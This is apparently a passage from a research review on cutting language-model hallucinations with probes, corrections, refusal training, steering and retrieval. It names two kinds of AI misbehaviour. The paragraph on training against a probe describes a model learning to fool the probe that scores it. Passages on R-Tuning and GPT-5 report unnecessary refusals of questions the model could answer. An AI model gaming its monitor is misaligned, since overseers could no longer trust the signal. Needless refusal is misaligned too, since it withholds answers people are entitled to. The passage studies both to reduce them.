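Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running while the model writes. The trained model alone hallucinated 10 percent less. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The full system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. Running the probes on the untrained model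 and inserting its corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent.

The model made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2 points.

Of every 100 hallucinations the trained model still produced, the probes caught 56. The model corrected about 12 of those, properly retracted 20 and mishandled the other 24. The corrected hallucinations are the best candidates for reporting failures, because the model could supply the right information once the system questioned the claim.

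Training against a probe could teach a model to fool it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the reward from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could earn a higher reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own hidden states. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful practice tasks, takes the same precaution. It also reports that an accurate probe can be a poor reward if it gives almost the same score to everything the model currently produces.

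The probes seem to still work after the training. When Prasad and colleagues ran the two reward probes on the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's, the shares of corrected and retracted claims stayed essentially the same, though they checked this in only one training run. The probe that flags hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.94 on its original test data. On the trained model, with corrections left out of the text, 88 percent of its flags were right and it caught 61 percent of hallucinations. These figures can't be compared directly with AUROC, so they don't show whether the probe became less accurate. Gemini labelled the training data and graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini consistently makes.

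### When the repair does not fit the error

Two questions from Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 study show why it matters to diagnose a wrong answer correctly. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, PaLM 2-S usually gave answers such as "film director" or "actor", but the right answer, "journalist", appeared among its samples. When asked where Benedict is located, it named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the right answer, Hubbard County.

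Training the model to refuse both questions would prevent both errors, but it would also give up the chance of getting "journalist" by thinking first or by letting a probe choose among several answers. With R-Tuning, for example, Qwen lost more than half of its right answers. Even 256 failed attempts don't prove that a fact is missing, since the probe in *Inside-Out* picked out some right answers that the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts.

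A larger share of refusals could be unnecessary in a strong model. On Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 failed to show knowledge of about 39 in every 100 facts without thinking, but recovered about 22 of those with thinking. If its developers had trained it to refuse all 39, more than half of the refusals would have been unnecessary. This is an upper estimate because the test for knowledge is so strict.

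Steering would be the opposite mistake on the Benedict question if the model never stored the location. Pushing the model along a truth direction might make "Louisiana" less likely, but it wouldn't favour Hubbard County over thousands of other places. At best the model would refuse to answer, and at worst it would make another confident guess. Retrieval could answer both questions, so it is the safer repair when the cause of the error is uncertain, although for McGrew it would mean searching for a fact the model may already have stored.
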